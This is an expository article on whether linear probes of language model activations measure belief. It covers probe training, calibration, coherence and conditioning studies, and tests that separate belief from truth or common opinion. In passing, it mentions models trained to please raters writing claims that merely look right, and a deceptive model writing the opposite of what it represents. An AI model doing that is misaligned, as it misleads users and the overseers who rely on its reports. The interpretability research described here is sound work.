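# Do linear probes measure what a language model believes? Global belief, sentiment and the tests that tell them apart

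## What a linear probe for belief measures

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activity of a neural network to find out what information that activity carries. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed it as a tool for studying what each successive layer contributes. Since about 2022, researchers have also used linear probes to test whether the activity inside large language models, the systems behind chatbots, separates true sentences, such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia", from false ones. Often it does, and many researchers then read the probe's output as the model's degree of belief in the sentence. A probe read this way is a belief probe. For example, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, train probes on 12 language models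 and count a statement among a model's beliefs when the probe gives "true" a higher probability than "false" or "neither".

### From text to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Each token gets a vector, a list of numbers the model learned in training, which then passes through a long stack of layers.

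Every layer does two things, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains with the prompt "New Orleans is in". First, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector over "in" picks up information from "New", "Orleans" and "is". Then a small conventional neural network processes each token's vector separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector instead of replacing it (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023, *Inference-Time Intervention*). After the last layer, the model converts the vector over the final token into probabilities for the next token, which should be high for "Louisiana" and low for "banana".

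An activation is the model's vector for one token at one layer. A ten-token sentence in a model with 40 layers therefore yields 400 activations, each typically thousands of numbers long. The usual linear probe takes just one of these as input and has no access to the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to judging whether someone believes a claim using only a scan of their brain as they consider it.

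### What the probe learns

Most belief probes learn from labelled sentences. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, generated theirs from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and "x is larger than y", and kept to facts that the models had very probably learned. For questions, it is now common to pair each one with a correct answer and an incorrect one, preferably a mistake the model itself has produced, then run both through the model and save the activation over the last token, as in *LUMOS* (2026). In both designs, the label records whether the statement or answer is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that this may differ from what the model has stored. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is labelled false even if the model's training data never mentioned Bissau.

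The probe itself is one line of arithmetic:

score = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·x multiplies each number in x by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ maps any sum to a number between 0 and 1. We can also picture w as an arrow in activation space, and the line along it is the probe's direction. The score depends only on how far along that line an activation lies, so two activations that differ only at right angles to it get the same score.

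Logistic regression finds w and b by minimising a penalty over the training sentences. Each true sentence contributes −log(score) and each false one −log(1 − score), so a confident mistake adds far more to the penalty than a hesitant one. A mass-mean probe computes w directly, as the difference between the average activations of the true and false sentences. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained a probe without labels. They used contrast pairs, in which the same question is answered both "yes" and "no", and required only that the two scores be consistent and confident.

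Logistic regression and the mass-mean method can give different directions on the same data, and Marks and Tegmark proposed the mass-mean probe for that reason. In a toy version of their argument, each activation is two numbers. Truth shifts an activation by (1, 0), falsehood shifts it by (−1, 0), and an unrelated feature, such as the sentence's formality, adds a positive or negative multiple of (1, 1). Formality averages out over many sentences, so the mass-mean direction is (1, 0), the direction in which truth shifts activations. But scores along (1, 0) will misclassify any sentence whose formality is extreme enough to outweigh its truth value. Logistic regression moves toward (1, −1) instead. Formality cancels in scores along (1, −1), so every sentence is classified correctly, even though this is not the direction in which truth shifts activations.

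The direction (1, −1) is better for sorting sentences like those in the training set, while (1, 0) correctly describes how the model encodes truth. For sorting such sentences, Marks and Tegmark correct the mass-mean probe with the inverse of the covariance matrix (a table of how the activation's numbers vary together), which tilts the probe toward (1, −1). Researchers cannot tell from accuracy alone which direction they have found. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression and a close relative, the linear support vector machine, classified statements most accurately, and mass-mean probes did reasonably well. Small neural networks, which can draw curved boundaries, did worse than the best linear probes, so using straight boundaries does not seem to have reduced accuracy on those statements.

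### Which token and which layer

Attention in these models passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", the activation over "Riga" cannot carry the truth value of the sentence, because the claim is still incomplete at that point. Most probes therefore read the activation over the last token, where the model may have gathered the relevant information.

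To find where a model represents whether a claim is true, Marks and Tegmark ran an experiment on LLaMA-2-13B. They gave the model a prompt that ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked for a verdict, TRUE or FALSE. They then copied in activations from a matching prompt about Toronto, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how much the verdict shifted. It shifted when they replaced activations over the city's name, over the claim's last word and full stop, or at the very end of the prompt, where the verdict was already forming. They inferred that the activations over the last word and full stop represented the truth value. They trained their probes on the full stop, at layer 15 in this model, because activations over the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself. For example, sentences ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

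When a model has written a longer text itself, the last token is often a poor place to probe. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let models answer questions freely and trained probes to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. For Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions, a probe on the last token reached 0.71. A probe on the token that carries the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut, reached 0.85. The gain varies by model and task. For Llama-3-8b-instruct, AUROC rose only from 0.81 to 0.83 on the same trivia set, but from 0.82 to 0.95 on mathematics. More recent work such as *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) starts from these exact answer tokens.

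The layer matters as much. In the networks that Alain and Bengio studied, the classes became steadily easier to separate toward the output. Truth in language models mostly follows a different pattern. *How Context Shapes Truth* reports that accuracy peaked in the middle layers for every model and dataset tested. Li and colleagues used a separate probe for each attention head, one of the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer. In LLaMA-7B, probes on many heads did no better than chance, while the best, in the fourteenth layer, reached 83.3% accuracy.

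No theory predicts which layer is best, so researchers usually fit a probe at every layer and keep the one that performs best on held-out data, as *LUMOS* does. The choice of layer therefore depends on the labels, as the probe's weights do. Researchers also have to choose the format of the text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained its truth probe on plain sentences but applied it to chat transcripts. On held-out statements in chat format, the probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B, so it still mostly ranked true statements above false ones.

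### From a score to a probability

For a statement with activation x = (2, −1, 1), a probe with weights w = (0.8, 0.3, 0.4) and bias b = −0.2 computes a weighted sum of 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.82. Doubling the weights and the bias raises the sum to 3.0 and the score to 0.95. The score of a second statement, with an original sum of 0.5, rises from 0.62 to 0.73. Doubling doesn't change the probe's direction, the order of the statements or which side of 0.5 each one falls on, so the two probes have the same accuracy and AUROC. But the original probe gives the first statement odds of about 4 to 1, while the doubled one gives it odds of about 20 to 1.

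*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) covers the general case, usually called temperature scaling. Multiplying all of a classifier's raw outputs by a positive number changes its probabilities but never its predictions. A probe's direction therefore determines how it ranks statements, but the scale of its probabilities has to be set separately.

In logistic regression, the penalty for wrong predictions is supposed to set the scale of the weights, because it penalizes overconfident mistakes heavily. But an activation has thousands of numbers, while a training set may hold only a few hundred sentences, so some direction will usually separate the training sentences without any mistakes. Larger weights in that direction then always lower the penalty, and it never reaches a minimum. Mattei and Loureiro prove the corresponding result for temperature scaling, where a calibration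 set without errors pushes the fitted probabilities toward certainty. In practice, a second penalty on large weights stops the growth, and the researcher chooses its strength. That choice may explain the difference between 0.82 and 0.95. The scale of a mass-mean probe has even less justification, since the length of w is just the distance between two averages.

The remedy is calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) defines a classifier as calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct. A standard method, Platt scaling, keeps the raw sum z from the trained classifier and fits two numbers, a and c, on fresh labelled examples so that σ(az + c) matches the observed frequencies. To measure the remaining error, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and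 average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) shows that a probe on a forecasting model can rank forecasts as well as the probabilities the model writes in its answers, yet be better calibrated. The AUROCs are 0.756 and 0.758, but the calibration error is 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the written probabilities. Forecasts that the model put at 0.93 were correct only 70% of the time.

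Even a calibrated score can differ from the model's degree of belief, because calibration matches scores to how often statements are true. Suppose a model is completely certain of 100 statements, 20 of them false, and a probe cannot tell the false ones from the rest. Calibration against the truth labels will give each statement a score of 0.8, while the model's degree of belief in each is 1. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe a similar ambiguity in uncalibrated probes, where a score of 0.5 may mean that the model is uncertain or only that the probe cannot separate statements in that region.

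### Why researchers look inside the model

Asking a language model what it believes is unreliable, because Burns and colleagues give reasons to expect that its statements won't always match what it represents as true. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may produce claims that merely look right to them. Economists elicit honest estimates from people by paying for each forecast under a rule that rewards forecasters most for reporting the probability they really hold. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this doesn't work on a language model, which cannot receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can read every number inside the model, which nobody can do with a person.

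Li and colleagues found a 40% difference between the accuracy of probes on LLaMA-7B and the accuracy of the model's own answers, on questions chosen to trigger common misconceptions. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) made a more careful comparison in *Inside-Out*. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and measured how often a linear classifier ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. In all three models, the classifier did so more often than the best ranking based on the model's output probabilities. The relative improvement averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

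Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge is hidden. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) traces much of the gap between probes and outputs on a yes/no task to a bias toward one of the two answers. Without a probe, shifting the cut-off between "yes" and "no" by a single fitted number raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 84.8% to 94.2% in Qwen3-8B. Probes still did better than the outputs in every model where the study fitted them. Some apparently hidden knowledge can therefore be recovered from the output probabilities, so a fair test must compare a probe with outputs corrected in this way.

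There is also reason to expect a model's activations to encode truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false. In such text, whether the last statement was true helps to predict the next. The model first memorised individual facts, and only much later developed a linear separation between true and false, which improved its predictions.

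Researchers already use such probes to answer questions about belief. *Believe It or Not* (2025) applies them to models trained on invented facts, to test whether the models now treat those facts as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* applies them to models that speak in character, and cautions that the probe may be tracking coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

### The inference in four premises

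To get from a calibrated score of 0.82 to the statement that a model believes something to degree 0.82, one has to accept four things:

1. The model has belief-like states. Something inside it marks statements as more or less true, and the model uses that mark in working out what to write.
2. Those states form one distribution. A single probability function, the global belief distribution, covers the locations of cities as well as the uses of medicines, gives the same answer when the wording changes, and shifts in the proper way when evidence arrives.
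3. The model encodes that distribution along one direction, so that a weighted sum of an activation's numbers is enough to recover it.
4. Training found that direction, and not the direction of something that happened to vary with truth in the training sentences, such as sentiment or how likely the text is.

Each premise assumes the earlier ones but doesn't follow from them. A model could have belief-like states about cities and about medicines that no single probability function describes. It could have one distribution but encode it along several directions; Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, for instance, train separate probes for true, false and neither. Even if the right direction exists, the fitted probe could point elsewhere, as logistic regression did in the example with two numbers.

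Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling a representation belief-like. The readings should be mostly right where the model ought to be right (accuracy), and they should obey logic and probability (coherence). One way of decoding them should work in every domain (uniformity), and the representation should guide what the model writes (use). All four requirements come in degrees, so on this account a representation can be more or less belief-like.

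Many applications need much less than the four premises. An engineer who wants to flag wrong answers before users see them needs only a truth direction, which is a direction along which activations for true and false statements separate, for whatever reason. The separation does have to hold on the questions users ask.

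## What it would mean for a model to have one belief distribution

A model has a global belief distribution if one probability function, P, lies behind all its degrees of belief. P assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each proposition, meaning what a sentence claims as opposed to the words it uses, and it has to meet three conditions:

1. P obeys the probability axioms. For example, the values for a claim and its negation sum to 1.
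2. Paraphrases get the same value, because they express the same proposition.
3. Evidence changes degrees of belief by conditioning. After the model learns Q, its degree of belief in H becomes P(H|Q), which is P(H and Q) divided by P(Q).

Nobody can check P on every proposition, so researchers check short lists. In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) call a list of probabilities coherent if some probability function yields all of them. For instance, if every day is either warm or cold, the probabilities of "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must add up to the probability of "rainy".

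Suppose a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.4. If the forecaster treats these as fair prices, they will pay 1.1 for two tickets, one on each outcome, that together return exactly 1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Hess and Levine also cite a theorem by Predd and colleagues that doesn't rely on betting. Under any scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts, some coherent forecast (here, one whose probabilities add up to 1) scores better than the incoherent one whatever happens. For example, if the penalty is the sum of squared errors, changing the forecast to 0.65 and 0.35 lowers it from 0.25 to 0.245 if it rains and from 0.85 to 0.845 if it doesn't.

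### A global distribution still responds to context

A model's belief distribution P can be global even if the score for a sentence changes from prompt to prompt. Let H be "the street is wet" and Q be "it rained in the last hour". Suppose P gives 0.45 to both being true, 0.05 to H alone, 0.05 to Q alone and 0.45 to neither. Then P(H) is 0.5 and P(H|Q) is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. A model that gives H a probability of 0.5 on its own and 0.9 after learning Q can therefore be using the same P in both cases.

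If a model has a single belief distribution P, then P(H) is a weighted average of P(H|Q) and P(H|not Q), so it must lie between them. A model that gave H a probability of 0.9 after Q, 0.7 after not-Q and 0.5 with neither could not have a single distribution, because 0.5 is lower than both 0.9 and 0.7.

But reading a sentence is different from learning that it is true. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways a model might treat a premise in its prompt. It might take the premise as true, which gives H 0.9 in the example. Or it might ignore the assertion and rely on its own degree of belief in Q, which leaves H at 0.5. Both are consistent with a single P, so a test of conditioning must first establish what the model treats as evidence.

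### Next words, stated numbers and speakers

Language models produce several other probabilities that are easy to mistake for P. The most obvious is the next-token distribution, which assigns probabilities to pieces of text. These always sum to 1 because the last step of the computation normalizes them, so the sum is not evidence that the model's probabilities for claims are coherent. "New Orleans is in Louisiana" and "Louisiana is the state that contains New Orleans" are the same claim, but the second is much less likely as a string of words.

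Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how likely a claim is. The model generates that number like any other text. The number might reflect an internal state, but Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* that it might have little to do with the computations behind the model's choices.

A mixture over possible speakers is harder to distinguish from belief. Suppose a prompt leaves it open who is writing, and the claim is that antibiotics don't cure colds. The model puts 60% of the weight on a doctor, who gives the claim a probability of 0.99, and 40% on a misinformed poster, who gives it 0.10. The average is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.634. This is a forecast of how strongly the writer will endorse the claim. It matches neither speaker's degree of belief, and it need not match the model's.

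A weighted average of probability functions is itself a probability function, so checking the probability axioms won't reveal the mixture, but changing the evidence about the speaker might. For example, if bad spelling in the prompt raises the poster's weight to 95%, the average falls to 0.14, even though spelling is no evidence about antibiotics.

### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

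The definition of P concerns a model's degrees of belief, wherever they are stored. Herrmann and Levinstein instead start with a particular representation inside the model and a method for decoding it, which they judge by accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

They require accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. If a model represented truth badly but still performed well, something other than belief would explain its success. They apply this requirement only to settled facts that the model should have learned in training. Similarly, someone interpreting an unknown language starts with remarks about the rain rather than monetary policy, and can still conclude that the speaker has many false beliefs. Errors about free will or Keynesian economics therefore don't count against a representation.

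Coherence requires the values a decoding method assigns to obey the probability axioms and to stay the same when a sentence is paraphrased. The method must also work on compound sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". One reason for requiring coherence comes from decision theory, where many separate arguments conclude that rational degrees of belief obey the axioms. The other is that a method is partly measuring the wording if it gives different values to "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", which describe the same scene. People are incoherent too, and theories of belief still apply to them, so Herrmann and Levinstein require only that a model be coherent enough, though they don't say how coherent that is.

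Uniformity mostly benefits researchers, because they can use a decoding that works for cities, numbers and job candidates on questions where nobody knows the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall between the ideal case, where one direction at one layer represents the truth of every sentence, and the worst case, where no direction works even within a narrow subject. A direction that marked truth for some subjects and falsehood for others would count against uniformity. But if the truth of compound sentences reliably became readable at later layers than that of simple ones, a method that allowed for this could still be uniform.

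The last criterion, use, rules out information that a probe can read but that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. To test this, researchers can push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood and see whether the model recommends taking a newspaper into the rain instead of an umbrella. The criterion is loose because nobody fully knows how a model chooses its words. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one could use the same true belief to write opposite things.

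None of the four criteria covers how beliefs should change over time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave this open, partly because philosophers agree less about it than about how beliefs should fit together at one time. The conditioning requirement in the definition of P therefore goes beyond those criteria.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object that a state could meet all four criteria without being a belief. A lawyer can accept a client's innocence for the purposes of a trial and act on it without believing it. Such acceptance can guide output, cover many subjects and be fairly coherent. It differs from belief because it shifts with the practical stakes as well as the evidence. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to vary stakes and evidence separately, and Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes are fine-grained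 enough to register the difference.

### Reasons for and against expecting one distribution

The main reason to expect a single distribution is that it would help a model predict text. The location of New Orleans matters in an encyclopedia, a travel blog and a quiz, and a model that stores it once can use it in all of them. The small model that Ravfogel and colleagues trained predicted text better once it separated true statements from false ones. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger pre-trained models tended to follow Bayes' rule more closely when their probabilities changed, with a correlation of 0.906 between how closely they followed it and the logarithm of model size. This suggests that larger models may be learning coherent models of the world.

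But the theorem about incoherent forecasts assumes that someone scores the forecasts together, on the claims themselves. Training scores a language model on the next token of one passage at a time, and a claim and its paraphrase may never appear together. A model might therefore predict well even if the probabilities it gives the two only roughly agree.

Hess and Levine suggest instead that a model's beliefs come from a bundle of internal heuristics that sometimes conflict. One heuristic might depend on how often two names appear together, and another on what kind of source is speaking. They propose training several probes and checking how closely the readings fit a single probability function. A close fit would mean that the model has beliefs about those claims, while a poor fit would mean either that it has none or that the probes found the wrong heuristics. However, a model with conflicting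 heuristics could still have a single distribution. A weather forecaster can combine several disagreeing simulations into one probability of rain, and a model might combine its heuristics in the same way before it uses the result.

Models may also keep separate stores for separate subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein say that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. Friedman and Duede compare this with theories of fragmented belief in people, which hold that different situations bring out different beliefs in the same person. Separate storage alone is compatible with P, since facts about cities and facts about medicines could be stored in different places and still fit one probability function. The problem for P arises when the model gives the same claim different values in different tasks.

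The most serious doubt about whether a model has one belief distribution is that it can speak as many different personas. In an essay on the psychology of language models, Wilder, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, asks whether beliefs belong to the base model, the model with a particular prompt, or the model with a whole conversation. If a model is a platform that simulates many agents, its personas can disagree without fault, as characters in a novel do. But if it is an agent with its own beliefs beneath the personas, their disagreement may show that those beliefs are incoherent.

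One reply is that a model needs a shared stock of facts to simulate many speakers. To write a character who is looking for her keys in the wrong drawer, it helps to keep track of where the keys really are. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) found that linear probes could decode both what a story's character believes and what an observer with full information would believe. This is consistent with a separate record of the facts, but the observer could be one more simulated perspective, like an all-knowing narrator. Experiments with personas test more directly whether the model keeps such a record.

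### Whether models' stated probabilities are coherent

Most of the evidence on coherence comes from asking models for probabilities. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's answers systematically broke the rules of probability. For instance, the probabilities it gave for an event and its complement did not reliably sum to 1.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three newer models' forecasts of real events. They tested whether two descriptions of the same event got the same probability, whether the probabilities of exhaustive alternatives summed to 1, and whether a broader event got at least as high a probability as a narrower one it contains. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than at least 90%. When they asked each question in a separate chat, over half of the question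 sets failed for almost every model and rule. When they asked related questions in one chat, failures fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models know the rules but lack a persistent common representation to draw on in separate chats. The first claim is convincing, since a model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one fit them. The second is less certain, because a model with one stable P would fail the same test if its answers varied randomly between chats. In principle, any inconsistency, however small, allows a Dutch book.

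In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) separated random variation from lasting disagreement. He gave seven current models short sets of invented records and asked each question in a separate call. In one item, a newspaper reports that a textile plant will not close, and the model must judge from the records whether the newspaper is careful. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The coherence test makes the same calculation with the model's own answers and compares the result with its direct answer for that probability, so a model can pass even if all its answers are wrong.

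GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came within 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points of coherence on average. In log-odds, Potash's main scale for comparing models, their gaps were 0.08 and 0.12, against 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the least coherent model. He also asked some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Gemini's gaps stayed similar across wordings. Gaps that persisted in this way mostly differed from question to question, so no fixed correction would remove them.

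The best models did well, but the facts were ones they had just read and could reason about before answering. The results show that a model can work out nearly coherent probabilities, not that it has them stored. The forecasts that Filbry and colleagues asked for depend more on stored knowledge, and they were much less coherent across chats, though the models were older.

Stated probabilities also depend on the instructions that accompany the question. Yamin and colleagues asked four model configurations for the probability that a patient had a given condition. Repeating the same prompt produced a standard deviation of about 0.10. Naming the error measure that would be used to score the answer shifted the probabilities by about 0.12, little more than the variation from repetition. Telling the model to reason in a Bayesian way shifted them by 0.19. For Llama 4 Scout, naming the error measure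 shifted them by about 0.22.

### Whether models update by conditioning

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tests updating with patient records from a diabetes dataset. The researchers showed seven models some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient was diabetic and recorded the probability of the one-letter answer. Then they revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. They also asked the models how likely those new measurements were with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to compute what the second probability should have been.

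The mean squared difference between the actual and computed answers was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, a typical gap of about 24 percentage points, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. The likelihoods could be at fault, since it's hard to say how probable a whole set of measurements is. But for every model except GPT-4o, both the computed answer and the model's first answer predicted the diagnosis better than its second answer did, so those models got worse with more information.

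*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports a better result, with GPT-4o's and Claude's posteriors largely matching those computed from their own priors and likelihoods. The test may have been easy, because in one of the paper's studies 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite, which forces the posterior to 1 whatever the prior was.

Newer models update much more accurately when they can reason before they answer. Filbry and colleagues invented protein classes with stated probabilities so they could calculate the correct update exactly. Without reasoning, no model updated accurately, and relying on the models' updates cut the rate of identifying the right protein by at least 30%. Models that could reason came close to the exact answer, except when the calculation required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in that case once it could run code.

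Probes typically read a statement's activation before the model has written any reasoning, so the condition without reasoning is usually the relevant one. Even if a model can reach the right posterior after reasoning at length, the activation over the statement may not contain that posterior.

### From incoherent answers to internal states

If a model's answers are incoherent, either the model doesn't have one P or its answers don't match it. The incoherence alone doesn't show which, but there is evidence for the second. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured how far the probabilities of statements and their negations were from summing to 1 in a single model, Qwen3.8-27B. The violation was 0.293 when the probability came from the first token of the answer and 0.122 when the model wrote it out. The weights were the same both times, so at least part of the incoherence came from how the model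 was asked.

Yamin and colleagues found signs that the stated probabilities leave out some of the models' information. They asked the same models for a diagnosis in a separate conversation. In all 16 combinations of model and dataset, the diagnosis helped predict whether the patient was really ill, even when the stated probability was already known. This would not happen if the stated probability contained everything the model had worked out about the patient's condition. The effect was often small, and it remained in 12 of the 16 combinations after they controlled for the other details of the case.

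Differences between roles are another possible source of incoherence. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends fixing a role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing coherence only within it, since it isn't clear that probabilities should agree across roles. This is a fair test of one role, but it can't show that the model has a global distribution. A global distribution would have to hold across roles too, unless the model is merely acting them.

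Examining a model's internal representations might show whether it has one belief distribution, and two studies suggest that these representations are more coherent than the model's answers. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in strategic games, internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule better than stated ones in early rounds, although both got worse as play went on. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu and Yan (2025) extracted probabilities from models' internal vectors that were more coherent than the ones the models reported.

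Both results depend on how the model is read. The games study depends on the assumption that its internal readings are beliefs. Zhu and Yan trained their method to make the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 1, so some of the coherence comes from the training. But the recovered probabilities were also close to the true ones. The constraint alone can't explain that, because giving every event a probability of 0.5 would also satisfy it.

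## Why correct labels and logical consistency do not single out belief

Researchers usually train a probe to match truth labels or to follow rules of logic, such as the rule that "yes" and "no" can't both be the correct answer to a question. Neither contains direct information about what the model believes, because the labels describe the world and the rules apply to anyone's opinions, not only the model's.

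### What labels reward

Suppose a model has a definite opinion about each of 1,000 statements and is wrong about 100 of them. A perfect probe of the model's beliefs would match the correct labels 90% of the time, and a perfect probe of truth would match them 100% of the time. Training on the labels therefore favours the truth probe, as does choosing the layer with the highest accuracy. A probe with 95% accuracy would disagree with the model on at least 50 statements, so even though it is more accurate than the perfect belief probe, it would be a worse measure of belief.

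A probe can be more accurate than the model because it learns from the labels how to use the information in the activations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare such a probe to someone who forecasts stock prices using only the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. By reversing every tip, the forecaster predicts prices accurately. But the forecasts aren't what the uncle believes, since he buys stocks based on his own predictions.

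Levinstein and Herrmann also worry that a probe may track a property that merely accompanies truth. Labels have to be beyond dispute, so researchers avoid sentences such as "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices". Nearly all the true sentences that remain are also commonly believed, easy to check online and socially acceptable to assert. A probe for "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community" would therefore pass a test against the labels. Better data can rule out some of these properties, but ruling out all of them would require labelling disputed claims, which nobody can do with confidence.

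If some labels are wrong, a probe for common opinion can score higher than a probe for truth. One dataset that Levinstein and Herrmann used includes the claim that humans have five senses, which many people would accept but which isn't clearly true.

### Testing a probe on the model's mistakes

It makes sense to train a probe on facts that the model has very probably learned, as Marks and Tegmark did, because the labels then match the model's beliefs as well as the truth. For the same reason, accuracy on such data can't show which of the two a probe reads. That takes statements the model gets wrong, and a test could work as follows:

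1. Ask the model about many statements, in several wordings, and keep those on which it gives the same answer every time.
2. Train the probe only on statements that the model judges correctly.
3. Apply the probe, unchanged, to the statements that the model judges incorrectly.

In the example above, the perfect belief probe was 10 percentage points less accurate than the perfect truth probe. On the 100 statements the model is mistaken about, the gap is 100 percentage points, because the belief probe contradicts the label every time.

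Some of the mistakes should be ones that few people make. On popular misconceptions that the model shares, a belief probe gives the same result as a probe for common opinion:

| Statement | Belief probe | Truth probe | Common-opinion probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, accepted by the model and by most people | high | high | high |
| False, accepted by the model and by most people | high | low | high |
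| False, accepted by the model but not by most people | high | low | low |

The weak point is the first step, which uses the model's answers as a stand-in for its beliefs. If the probe gives a low score to a false statement that the model calls true, the probe may be tracking truth instead of belief, or the model may represent the right answer but fail to give it. To tell which, researchers need other evidence of what the model believes. For instance, they could teach it an invented fact, as in *Believe It or Not*, or check whether it relies on the mistaken claim in other tasks.

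### When a probe and an answer disagree

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such disagreements in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers on all three datasets. For GPT-J, the difference was 0.7 percentage points on yes/no questions from web searches, 4.5 on science exam questions and 20.6 on claims written by crowd workers.

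They then sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the answer each were. Sometimes the answer was confidently wrong while the probe's prediction was uncertain, which they call confabulation. Sometimes the probe and the answer were reliable on different questions. Only disagreements in which the probe was confidently right and the answer confidently wrong suggest that the model represented the truth but wrote something else. These were rare for web searches and science exams and more common for the crowd workers' claims, but the probe also made many mistakes on those claims.

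Part of the probes' advantage came from the labels. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs so that its answers benefited from labels too. Its answers then beat the probe by 6.9 points on science exams and 4.0 on the crowd workers' claims, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on web searches.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers read the model's output. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction from 50 labelled questions and used it to answer multiple-choice questions. In models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this beat choosing the most probable answer text by up to 32 points on general knowledge and science, and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. But the probability of a text depends on its wording as well as its content, and the 50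 labelled questions indicate what kind of answer the benchmark counts as correct. A large gap may therefore reflect a poor baseline as well as unused knowledge in the activations.

The gains are much smaller against stronger baselines. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined several output-side signals and then added the activations. On multiple-choice questions, this raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a second task, where the labels depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. The activations alone worked better on this task than on the first, but knowing only which identifier was involved gave an AUROC of 0.983 with Qwen, so a probe could do well by recognising the identifier.

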